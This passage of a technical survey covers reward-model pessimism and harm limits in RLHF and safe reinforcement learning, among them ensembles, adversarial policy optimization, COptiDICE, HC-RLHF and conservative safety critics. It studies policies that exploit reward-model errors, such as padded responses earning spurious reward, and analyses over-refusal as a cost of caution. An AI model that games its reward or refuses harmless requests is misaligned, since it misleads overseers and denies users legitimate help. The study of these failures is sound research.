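$$\tilde{R} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

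where μ is the mean and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so the designer no longer has to choose c. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and could take different values. The resulting default for c can be far from values that worked in practice. A KL coefficient of 0.01 implies c = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in one of their PPO comparisons. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned c may compensate for variances that do not match the real uncertainty.

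Hahami and colleagues derive a second version of the formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. This version raises uncertain rewards instead of lowering them, so the formula alone does not determine whether to be pessimistic. Choosing the pessimistic version requires a separate reason to fear overestimates more than underestimates, such as the overestimation theorem from offline reinforcement learning.

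### Ten reward models, two of them opposed

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with a suspect response that eight of ten reward models score highly and two do not. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Variance penalty, c = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
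| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the exact value is −0.1 × log(0.8e⁻¹⁰ + 0.2e¹⁰), or about −0.84. The eight favourable scores contribute almost nothing to that sum. The variance penalty gives 0.6 − 5 × 0.64 = −2.6, which is lower than any member's score. The penalty gives a value below all the scores whenever β is below 0.2, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value.

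A penalized score below every member's score can lead to a bad choice. If all ten members score another response at −2, its variance is zero, so its penalized score is also −2. It then beats the disputed response, which has a penalized score of −2.6, even though every member scores the disputed response higher. Raising a member's score can also lower a response's penalized score. If the eight members that gave the disputed response 1 gave it 2 instead, its mean would rise to 1.4, but its variance would rise to 1.44, and its penalized score would fall from −2.6 to −5.8. The exact formula has neither problem, because raising a member's score never lowers the result.

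The variance penalty is not pessimistic enough at β = 0.5 and β = 1. It does not account for the skew in the scores, two of which are far below the mean and eight slightly above it.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. When β is small, the exact formula depends heavily on any single low score, and a few members give poor estimates of the distribution's finer features. They also estimate its variance poorly. The relative error is about 71% with five members, and reducing it to 20% would take 51. With c = 50, even a small error in the variance becomes a large error in the reward.

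### Adversarial policy optimization

A separate penalty for each response can be more pessimistic than the uncertainty warrants, because a reward model's errors on different responses are linked. Suppose the true reward of response A is 3 + u and that of response B is 3 − u, where u is unknown but between −1 and 1. Scoring each response by its own worst case gives both a value of 2, and so gives 2 to a policy that chooses each half the time. But no single u makes both responses worth 2, and the policy's expected reward is 3 whatever u is.

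Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use these links. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features e by a list of weights and adds up the products. Zhang and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a response as

$$b\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

where the matrix M summarizes the features of all the training responses and b depends on the desired confidence. The result is small when the training data contain many responses with similar features. It needs only one reward model.

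Adversarial policy optimization looks for the worst plausible set of weights for the policy as a whole, instead of a different set for each response. It also uses the same weights to score a collection of acceptable reference responses, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. The method maximizes

$$\big(\text{average reward of the policy} - \text{average reward of the references}\big) - b\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

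where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the references. The policy pays for uncertainty only to the extent that its responses differ from the references in ways the data do not cover.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter models on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and on a summarization dataset, combining GPT-4's judgements with human labels. Against ordinary PPO, it won 31% of the dialogue comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. On summaries it won 75% and lost 18%. It also beat a version that used the same uncertainty measure but penalized each response separately, by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue and 67% to 30% on summaries.

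The reference responses account for only part of this gain. On summaries, the full method beat a version without them by 74% to 17%, but it also beat PPO with the same references and no pessimism by 55% to 39%.

### Changing the reward model or the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model without estimating uncertainty at all. After ordinary training, they fine-tune it to minimize

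$$\big(\text{score of best-of-}n\text{ responses} - \text{score of reference responses}\big) + w \times \text{prediction loss}$$

where the prediction loss measures how badly the model fits the human comparisons and w is its weight. The first part lowers the scores of whichever responses currently come out on top. The prediction loss resists any change that would contradict the comparisons, so scores fall mostly where the comparisons leave them undetermined.

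On a summarization task with models of about a billion parameters, an AI judge compared the results with summaries written by people. Picking the best of 64 summaries with the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The results with PPO were more mixed:

| Training | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the ordinary reward | 40.2% | 7.2% |
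| PPO on the pessimistic reward | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to severe overoptimization and the pessimistic reward did not. But the pessimistic reward's best result was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mostly replaced the KL penalty. The policy trained with the pessimistic reward also moved much further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 114 compared with 9.2, which shows that distance from the reference policy does not by itself mean poor quality. The gain was larger on a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where Xu and colleagues' method scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

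*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* keeps the average reward of an ensemble but multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of that response's reward. The penalty for making a response more likely therefore grows with the reward models' disagreement about it. The experiment compared 80 small GPT-2 policies trained with this penalty to 80 trained with the ordinary one, using ten reward models for training and a larger one for evaluation. Of the ordinary policies, 29% scored below the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, were statistically indistinguishable.

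In six further tests, language models gave a range of scores in place of an ensemble, and the share of policies below the reference fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The prompt asked the models how much a diverse population would disagree, which is different from model uncertainty.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unusual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model alone picked a correct answer from 512 candidates 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 candidates rose to 81.1%.

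Most of that gain remained when the system chose the answer with the lowest prediction error, without using the reward score, and it was correct 80.3% of the time. The reward model still mattered because its features determined which answers counted as typical. In a separate comparison, choosing by prediction error alone gave 79.8% accuracy with those features and 72.9% with features from a random network. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, prediction error alone picked a correct answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% when it was combined with the reward score and 1.7% for the reward score alone. Penalising unusual answers may work well in mathematics, where mistakes can take many forms. If a chatbot typically refuses to answer delicate questions, the same penalty would favour refusing.

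### When helpfulness and harm share one score

Many developers train a single reward model on judgments of which response is better overall, so its score covers both helpfulness and harm. Zhang and colleagues did this in their dialogue experiment, and their win rates do not show how much of the improvement was in safety.

With a shared score, reward pessimism acts partly as harm pessimism. Suppose the disputed response in the ten-member example is a detailed answer to a chemistry question, and all ten members score a refusal at 0. The mean rule picks the answer and the worst-case rule picks the refusal. The worst-case rule has prevented a harm the mean rule would have allowed if the two low scores reflect a real danger, but it has caused an over-refusal if they result from misclassifying a harmless question as dangerous. The ten scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only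 those scores can distinguish them. The two low scores might also reflect something unrelated to harm, such as the answer's length.

A shared score can hide disagreement as well. Suppose the score equals helpfulness minus twice the harm. Half the members rate a detailed answer at 6 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, and the other half rate it at 2 and 1. Every member's overall score is 0, so the ensemble appears to agree, and none of the three rules lowers the score. But if the harm limit were 2.5, half the members' harm ratings would exceed it. This cancellation is likely whenever more detail makes an answer both more useful and more dangerous, and a developer can detect it only by scoring harm separately.

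### When harm has its own score

When a designer scores reward and harm separately, pessimism about reward no longer reflects uncertainty about harm. It can still change how much harm a policy does, and the effect depends on how the designer combines the scores.

When the weight on harm is fixed, lowering reward estimates shifts the balance towards refusing. Suppose an answer has a reward of 6 ± 2 and a harm of 2, a refusal has a reward of 1 ± 0.1 and no harm, and the weight on harm is 1.5. The answer scores 6 − 3 = 3, which is higher than the refusal's 1. If the designer subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the answer's score falls to −1 and the refusal's to 0.8. The system now refuses because of uncertainty about how helpful the answer is, even though its estimate of harm has not changed.

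When a limit on average harm is binding, the policy's estimated average harm equals that limit, so reward pessimism changes only which responses account for that harm. The true average could rise or fall, depending on whether the cost model underestimates the harm of the newly favoured responses.

Some methods that are cautious about reward would not be cautious if applied to harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its example, a padded response gets a spurious reward of 20 and a good one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so ordinary training discourages the good response. The modified algorithm gives a response less influence the more uncertain its reward is, which leaves the padded response with almost none.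 Applied to a harm score, the same rule would barely discourage a response with a high but uncertain harm estimate, whereas pessimism about harm would discourage it more strongly than the estimate alone would.

Pan and colleagues did train a model to predict harm, using severity ratings from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. On the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty, the model accounted for 98.5% of the variation in severity, compared with 95.5% for the best alternative. These results concern only prediction, and they leave broader tests of policies trained with the method to future work.

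## Raising uncertain harm estimates so that limits hold

Maximizing reward depends only on how the scores of different responses compare. If a reward model scores every response 5 points too high, the same response still scores highest. Whether a response meets a harm limit, however, depends on the score itself. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and a cost model scores every response 0.5 too low. A response with a true harm of 1.3 then gets a score of 0.8 and passes, even though the cost model ranks all the responses correctly.

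In *COptiDICE*, a paper on offline reinforcement learning with cost limits, Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) treat estimated reward and estimated cost differently. They argue that errors in estimated reward may be tolerable as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, whereas a limit uses the value of the estimated cost directly.

Errors in the reward model often change the order of the answers. In the earlier example with four candidates, the exploiting answer ranked first because of an error in its reward. Under a limit on average harm, the policy can lose reward even when the order is correct for each prompt. Suppose the limit leaves room to answer only one of two prompts, and both answers carry the same harm. Answering prompt A is worth 5 points more than refusing, and answering prompt B is worth 3 points more. If the reward model estimates these gains at 5 and 6, it correctly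 ranks answering above refusing on both prompts, but the policy answers B and gains 3 points instead of 5.

A policy with wrong reward estimates is less helpful, but it still stays within the harm limit if its harm estimates are right and it respects them. Accurate reward estimates don't keep a policy within the limit when its harm estimates are wrong. For a designer whose priority is the limit, this is the best reason to apply the caution to the harm estimates.

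### Limiting an upper estimate of cost

COptiDICE learns from a record of states, actions, rewards and costs. For each recorded state and action, it estimates a weight w, the ratio of how often the new policy would visit that pair to how often the pair appears in the data. Averaging w times the recorded cost gives an estimate of the new policy's cost. A penalty on weights far from 1 keeps the policy close to the data, which is a crude form of reward pessimism.

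The naive version of the method requires the estimated cost to be within the limit. The cost-conservative version imagines an adversary who may reweight the records to make the cost look as high as possible:

$$C_{\text{high}} = \max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_p[w\,C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \text{data}) \le \varepsilon$$

The reweighted records must also stay consistent with how states follow one another. Hahami and colleagues used a similar adversary to lower rewards. As an example, suppose every w is 1, there is only one step, and 10% of the records have a cost of 1 while the rest have a cost of 0. The plain estimate is 0.10, and with ε = 0.01 the adversary can raise it to about 0.145. With ε = 0, the method is the same as the naive version.

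Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 small random environments with a cost limit of 0.1, using between 10 and 2,000 recorded trajectories. In one set of tests, the policy that produced the data had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit. A standard solver that took the data at face value broke the limit badly when data were scarce and did not improve the reward. The naive version, which stays close to the data, improved the reward and broke the limit less. The cost-conservative version kept to the limit much more strictly and still earned more reward than the standard solver.

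In the other set, the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11. Every method except the cost-conservative one broke the limit severely, because staying close to the data meant staying close to a policy that broke it. The cost-conservative version generally met the limit, but it gave up some reward when the dataset was very small. Tests on simulated robots gave similar results. The naive version often exceeded the limit, especially when most of the recorded trajectories did. A larger ε produced a more cautious policy.

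These results matter for language models because the KL penalty also keeps a policy close to its starting point. Safe RLHF, for example, started from a model that often gave harmful responses. In that case, a KL penalty may prevent overoptimization of the reward, but it pulls the policy towards harmful behaviour.

COptiDICE's upper estimate of the cost accounts for error from having too few records, but it assumes the cost in each record is correct. A chatbot's costs come from a cost model, which has errors of its own.

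### The missing zero point

A harm limit needs a zero point, but comparisons alone do not supply one because they leave a constant in the scores undetermined. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a model's scores could be 3 points higher for every response about medicine and 2 points lower for every response about chemistry without contradicting any comparison.

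The damage depends on the kind of limit. Write b(x) for the constant added on prompt x. Under a limit on average harm,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y) + b(x)] = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[b(x)]$$

and the last term is the same for every policy. If half the prompts concern medicine and half chemistry, the estimated average is always 0.5 too high, so the limit is 0.5 stricter than the designer intended. That error changes if the mix of prompts changes. A limit on each response does worse. Medical answers look 3 points more harmful than they are, which causes over-refusal, and chemistry answers look 2 points less harmful, which causes overlooked harm.

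Harm pessimism cannot fix this. If all the members of an ensemble centre their scores on zero, they will agree about where zero is, but that agreement comes from the training method rather than from evidence about harm.

One remedy is to have people label each response as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues imagine a response that lies exactly on the boundary between the two and has a cost of zero. Each unsafe label then counts as a comparison in which the real response is more harmful than the imagined one, and each safe label as the reverse. This ties zero to human judgement, but imperfectly, because the sign of the resulting cost score sometimes did not match the safety label.

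Another remedy is to set the limit relative to the reference policy, for instance by requiring average harm to be at least 2 points below the reference policy's. The constants then cancel, but Latham and Moharrami stress that this is a different requirement. A policy can be much less harmful than a very harmful reference policy and still be unacceptable.

### Tightening the limit by the estimation error

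With a calibrated zero, a designer can work out how much to tighten the limit. Latham and Moharrami maximize one learned score while keeping the average of another above a minimum. If the second score measures harmlessness, this is a harm limit with the sign reversed. Let ε_C be an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the error in any response's estimated harm Ĉ. In its basic form, their method requires the estimated average to be within the limit τ, so the true average can exceed τ by as much as ε_C, plus a small error from stopping the computation early. Their conservative variant instead requires

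$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{C}(x,y)] + \varepsilon_C \le \tau$$

As long as the error bound holds, the true average harm is within the limit. The variant uses the estimated reward with a KL penalty but no deduction for uncertainty, so it is pessimistic only about harm. It first checks whether any policy can satisfy the tightened limit with room to spare, by testing the policy that chooses the response with the lowest estimated harm on every prompt. If that policy fails, the algorithm stops without returning one. Otherwise, it finds the weight λ on harm by repeatedly halving an interval and returns the end of the interval that satisfies the tightened limit.

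The guarantee also limits how much worse the result is than the best policy within the original limit. Apart from a numerical error that shrinks with each halving, the loss is at most

$$\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon_R,\; \frac{\varepsilon_R^2}{2\beta}\Big) + 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_C$$

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward estimates and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 2. If both errors are 0.1, the reward error contributes 0.05 to the bound and the harm error 0.4. If both fall to 0.01, the contributions are 0.0005 and 0.04. A tenfold improvement in the estimates reduces the reward term a hundredfold and the harm term only tenfold.

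Small reward errors matter less than small harm errors because the KL penalty gives the objective a smooth peak. A small reward error moves the policy slightly off the peak, where the objective is nearly flat. A harm error moves the limit, which changes the policy's value in proportion to the error. This makes the argument about tolerable reward errors more exact, but it relies on the KL penalty. With β = 0.01 and errors of 0.1, the reward term rises to 0.2.

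The theory makes two strong assumptions, that the true scores are linear functions of known features and that the algorithm can calculate averages over all prompts and responses exactly. If the model cannot represent the true harm, more comparisons may not reduce the error. The accompanying experiment tests the basic algorithm, not the conservative variant. It uses PKU-SafeRLHF, with two candidate responses per prompt, and maximizes safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness.

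### What the margin costs

A simple calculation bounds the reward a designer gives up by raising harm estimates. Suppose the best policy that truly respects the limit τ has a raised harm estimate of τ + u, so harm pessimism rules it out. Suppose also that a safe baseline has a raised harm estimate of τ − s, leaving slack s, and earns G less reward than that policy.

The designer could mix the two, using the baseline with probability p and the better policy otherwise. The mixture's raised harm is

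$$p(\tau - s) + (1-p)(\tau + u) = \tau + u - p(s+u)$$

This equals τ when p = u/(s + u). The mixture gives up a fraction p of the reward gap. Harm pessimism selects the policy with the highest reward among all those whose raised harm is within the limit, and the mixture is one of them, so

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{u}{s+u}\,G$$

With u = 0.05, s = 0.2 and a gap of 10, p is 0.2 and the loss is at most 2. The loss can reach 5 if u is 0.2, and 8 if u is 0.8. Without slack, the bound allows a loss of the whole gap. If even the baseline's raised harm exceeds the limit, there may be no acceptable policy.

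*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of mixture for a margin κ that is equal for all policies. The baseline's share is κ/φ, where φ is the baseline's slack before the designer adds the margin. In the example above, the share is again 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Slack also affects how much data a designer needs. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that no offline algorithm can ensure zero violation unless some policy has slack. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the number of samples needed to guarantee that a limit holds grows with one over the square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the number of samples.

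For a chatbot, the obvious safe baseline is to refuse everything, so the mixture in the example would refuse a fifth of all requests at random. Training can do better by teaching the chatbot to refuse requests whose raised harm estimate is large compared with the reward, so the actual loss is usually smaller than the bound. But the chatbot then refuses requests whose harm estimates are high or uncertain, and these are not necessarily the harmful ones.

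G is a gap in the score that the designer maximizes, so errors in the reward model can make the true loss larger. The bound also assumes that the designer raises the harm estimate for each response separately. A margin based on how widely harm varies across responses can behave differently, because mixing two policies can widen that variation.

### Conservative safety critics

Robotics researchers have tried harm pessimism on systems that learn by acting. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action in a given state is to end in failure, such as a fall. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train one to overestimate this risk by reversing the penalty in Conservative Q-Learning:

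$$\min_{Q_C}\; w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here Q_C is the estimated risk, D is the recorded experience and w sets the strength of the pessimism. The bracketed term now raises the estimates instead of lowering them, mostly for actions that the current policy π favours but has rarely tried.

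The robot uses the critic in training, where the estimated risk takes the place of harm in a Lagrangian objective, and again before each action. It samples up to 100 actions and takes one with the lowest estimated risk, aiming to stay below the threshold

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \text{recent failure rate}\big)$$

where χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and γ is the discount factor. With χ = 0.03, a recent failure rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the robot has recently failed more often than χ allows, the threshold is negative, and the robot takes the least risky action it can find.

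Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \text{sampling error} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \text{a term for the change in policy}$$

where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of an action. Overestimation therefore offsets the other errors directly. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of only 0.0001 offsets an error of 0.01. But the last term contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at the same γ, so the bound is loose unless each update is very small.

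On simulated tasks that included steering a car past traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. A competing method that measured uncertainty with an ensemble of critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with the limit χ set to 0, the robots failed quite often at the start, because a critic that learns only from failure signals needs some examples of failure before its estimates are useful.

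### Concentrating the caution

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics apply pessimism too evenly across actions. If a critic scores nearly every action as risky, its scores don't show which change would make the policy safer. In a task where a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards, the researchers compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with those of the true map. The mean squared error was 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.58 for a standard critic with no pessimism.

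Bethell and colleagues' own critic reduced the error to 0.10. It measures uncertainty by how much its parameters depend on each record. It pushes cost estimates up more strongly where uncertainty is high, and doubles the push where the predicted cost is also above average. It also trains its estimates for the most uncertain records towards a weighted average of the costs of similar, better-known ones. This step reduces uncertainty without any new observation, so a hazard surrounded by safe records could end up with a low estimate. Bethell and colleagues limit the size of each of these updates to keep mistakes local.

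After training, each system ran ten times per task with a cost budget of 5. CarGoal2 is the task with 20 hazards. In the other two, the car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons.

| Task | Critic | Reward | Cost | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | Standard | 11.5 | 31.2 | 100% |
| CarGoal2 | Conservative | 9.4 | 27.0 | 100% |
| CarGoal2 | Uncertainty-weighted | 9.5 | 20.3 | 100% |
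| CarButton1 | Standard | 2.6 | 0.0 | 50% |
| CarButton1 | Conservative | 4.0 | 7.9 | 70% |
| CarButton1 | Uncertainty-weighted | 6.4 | 15.9 | 100% |
| CarButton2 | Standard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0% |
| CarButton2 | Conservative | 6.3 | 14.1 | 80% |
| CarButton2 | Uncertainty-weighted | 8.5 | 13.6 | 100% |

The uncertainty-weighted critic completed every run, but it exceeded the budget on all three tasks, and on CarButton1 its cost was twice the conservative critic's. Costs also varied widely between runs (15.9 ± 28.4 in that case), so ten runs give little evidence about which critic is safer. During training the costs were closer, at 6.0 against 5.6 on CarButton1. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations on that task, but the comparison is with a system that has no safety mechanism.

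With the standard critic, the agent incurred no cost on CarButton2 but never completed the task, much like a chatbot that stays harmless by refusing everything. This critic had no built-in pessimism, so excessive caution can also come from how training weighs harm against reward.

### High-confidence limits for a chatbot

HC-RLHF, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, applies pessimism about harm to language models and releases a policy only after a statistical test. It first sets aside prompts for the test (4,000 in the main experiments). It then trains separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does.

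Next, it trains the policy under a stricter limit than the one the designer wants:

$$\text{mean}(C) + K \cdot \text{sd}(C) \le \tau \qquad\quad K = 4\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here sd is the standard deviation of cost across responses, B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of prompts set aside for testing, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The factors 4 and 2, which Chittepu and colleagues chose by experiment, allow for the optimizer's curse, which arises because training evaluates many policies on the same data. With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, K is about 0.5. If sd is 10, the training target is an average cost 5 points below the limit.

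As a side effect, using the standard deviation penalises costs far from the average in either direction. With K = 0.5, a response whose cost is already more than two standard deviations below the average gets a worse score if it becomes even less harmful.

Finally, the method applies the t-test bound to the policy's responses to the held-out prompts. If the policy fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", which is safe by definition in the theory. A developer might then go back to the original model, which could be more harmful than the policy that failed.

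The method guarantees that the probability of releasing a policy over the limit is at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. This guarantee comes entirely from the test on fresh prompts. The stricter training limit only makes a policy more likely to pass. The guarantee covers only a single attempt. If a developer trained ten policies that were all slightly over the limit and tested each on fresh prompts, the chance of at least one passing could be up to 65%.

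### What the guarantee leaves out

The test's margin accounts for sampling error in the average learned cost, but not for errors in the cost model itself. The training margin can be several points wide, so it may offset some of those errors in practice, but nobody sized it for that purpose. The test also checks only the average, so a limit on the whole distribution of harm needs a different method.

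Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its main experiments set the cost limit at zero, but nothing in the cost model's training places the boundary between safe and unsafe responses there. Chittepu and colleagues trained the model only on comparisons, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The test can therefore certify that the average learned cost is below zero without establishing that people find the responses acceptable.

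The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Suppose that 1% of prompts lead to responses with a harm score of 20 and the rest to responses with a score of −1. The average is −0.79, well below zero. If users discover the prompts that lead to harmful responses and their share rises to 10%, the average becomes 1.1, although the policy has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that changing language and adversarial rephrasing could weaken the guarantee in this way.

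### How HC-RLHF performed

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on small open models, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. They compared the responses overall on prompts from eight categories of harm, and compared helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 100 randomly chosen test prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
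| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF won more often on every measure, but its lead was clearer for helpfulness than for harmlessness, where chance could explain some of the difference because the samples had only 100 prompts. This is surprising because the method's distinguishing feature is a stricter harm limit, and tightening a limit cannot raise the highest reward a policy could achieve. Yet when the cost model rated both systems' responses safe, HC-RLHF's response also had the higher learned reward in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the improvement must therefore come from how training proceeded, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of harm pessimism.

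To check the guarantee, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts and a limit of zero. No released policy exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result narrowly supports the guaranteed maximum of 10%. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

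The team also tried stricter limits on LLaMA3.2-3B, with one run for each:

| Harm limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF within limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This is the most direct evidence that the margin works as intended. Safe RLHF aims for the limit itself, and it violated that limit at the two strictest settings. Both checks used the learned cost to decide whether a policy was safe, so they show that HC-RLHF controls the learned cost, but they don't show how well that cost tracks harm.

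The evaluation doesn't include an over-refusal rate. HC-RLHF's higher helpfulness ratings make widespread refusal unlikely, but they are averages over a mixed set of prompts. A model could answer most prompts better and still refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, particularly if the cost model assigns higher costs to alarming words. Such refusals would lower the average learned cost and make the safety test easier to pass.

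## Safe exploration: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

Conservative safety critics raise the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions while a robot learns by acting, but they don't determine how the robot should treat uncertain rewards. There is a good case for lowering estimates of those rewards when the dataset is fixed, but a system that can gather more data has a reason to raise them.

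### Why uncertain rewards become attractive

Suppose a system has tried action A so often that it knows the reward is 0.5. It has tried action B once and received 0.4. The margin of error for B is 0.3 after one try and 0.3/√n after n tries. If the system is pessimistic about reward, it values B at the low end of its range, 0.1, and picks A. It then gets no more data about B, so it picks A forever. If B's true reward is 0.7, the system loses 0.2 every time.

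Under an optimistic rule, the system compares A's 0.5 with B's 0.7 and tries B. If B keeps returning 0.4, its upper value drops below 0.5 at the tenth try and the system goes back to A, having lost 0.1 on each of nine extra tries. Trying the uncertain action either shows that it is good or produces the data that rule it out. Researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty.

A system that was optimistic about harm would correct its mistakes in the same way, but each correction would require some harm to happen. A system that is pessimistic about harm runs only trials that would be acceptable even if its harm estimates were somewhat too low. But if it overestimates an action's harm, it may never try the action and discover the error.

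### From constrained UCRL to OptPess-LP

Zheng and Ratliff (2020) combined the two ideas in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, following the rule "optimism in the face of reward uncertainty; pessimism in the face of cost uncertainty". Their algorithm, constrained UCRL, adds limits on harm to an earlier method, upper confidence reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, engineers know how a Mars rover moves, but not which places are worth visiting or which are hazardous.

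Each episode begins with h steps of a safe baseline. The algorithm then adds a margin to every average reward and every average cost, and uses these raised values to find the policy with the highest reward that keeps costs within the limits. In episode k it runs that policy for (k − 1)h steps, so the baseline takes up half of the second episode and 10% of the tenth.

With high probability, every policy it runs respects the limits. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with the best permitted policy, grows at most as T^(3/4) over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Running it for 100 times as many steps therefore multiplies the bound on total loss by about 32 and reduces the bound on average loss per step to about a third.

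Knowing in advance how actions change the state is a strong requirement. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) removed it with an algorithm called OptPess-LP.

### One episode of OptPess-LP

The algorithm runs for K episodes of H steps each, in a problem with S states and A actions. Every step has an average reward and an average cost between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with a safe baseline and the baseline's expected cost per episode. The slack is the harm limit τ minus that expected cost.

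An episode begins with an update of the estimates. For every step, state and action, the algorithm averages the rewards and costs it has seen so far, which gives r̂ and ĉ, and calculates how often each next state followed. It then adds a bonus to both averages:

$$r_{\text{high}} = \hat r + (1+SH)\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\text{slack}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}} \qquad\quad c_{\text{high}} = \hat c + (1+SH)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}}$$

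Here n is the number of earlier visits, and Z is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and the desired confidence. In the factor 1 + SH, the 1 covers error in the average reward or cost. The SH covers error in the transition probabilities, because the algorithm may misjudge the probability of each of S next states, and the total reward or cost that follows each one could be as large as H.

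Next, the algorithm checks the baseline by calculating its expected cost from the raised costs and the estimated transitions. If the limit is 5 and the baseline's true cost is 1, the result must be below the midpoint, 3. Until then, the algorithm runs the baseline, which it already knows is safe. Once the baseline passes, the algorithm considers every policy whose raised cost is at most 5. Liu and colleagues call this the pessimistically safe policy set.

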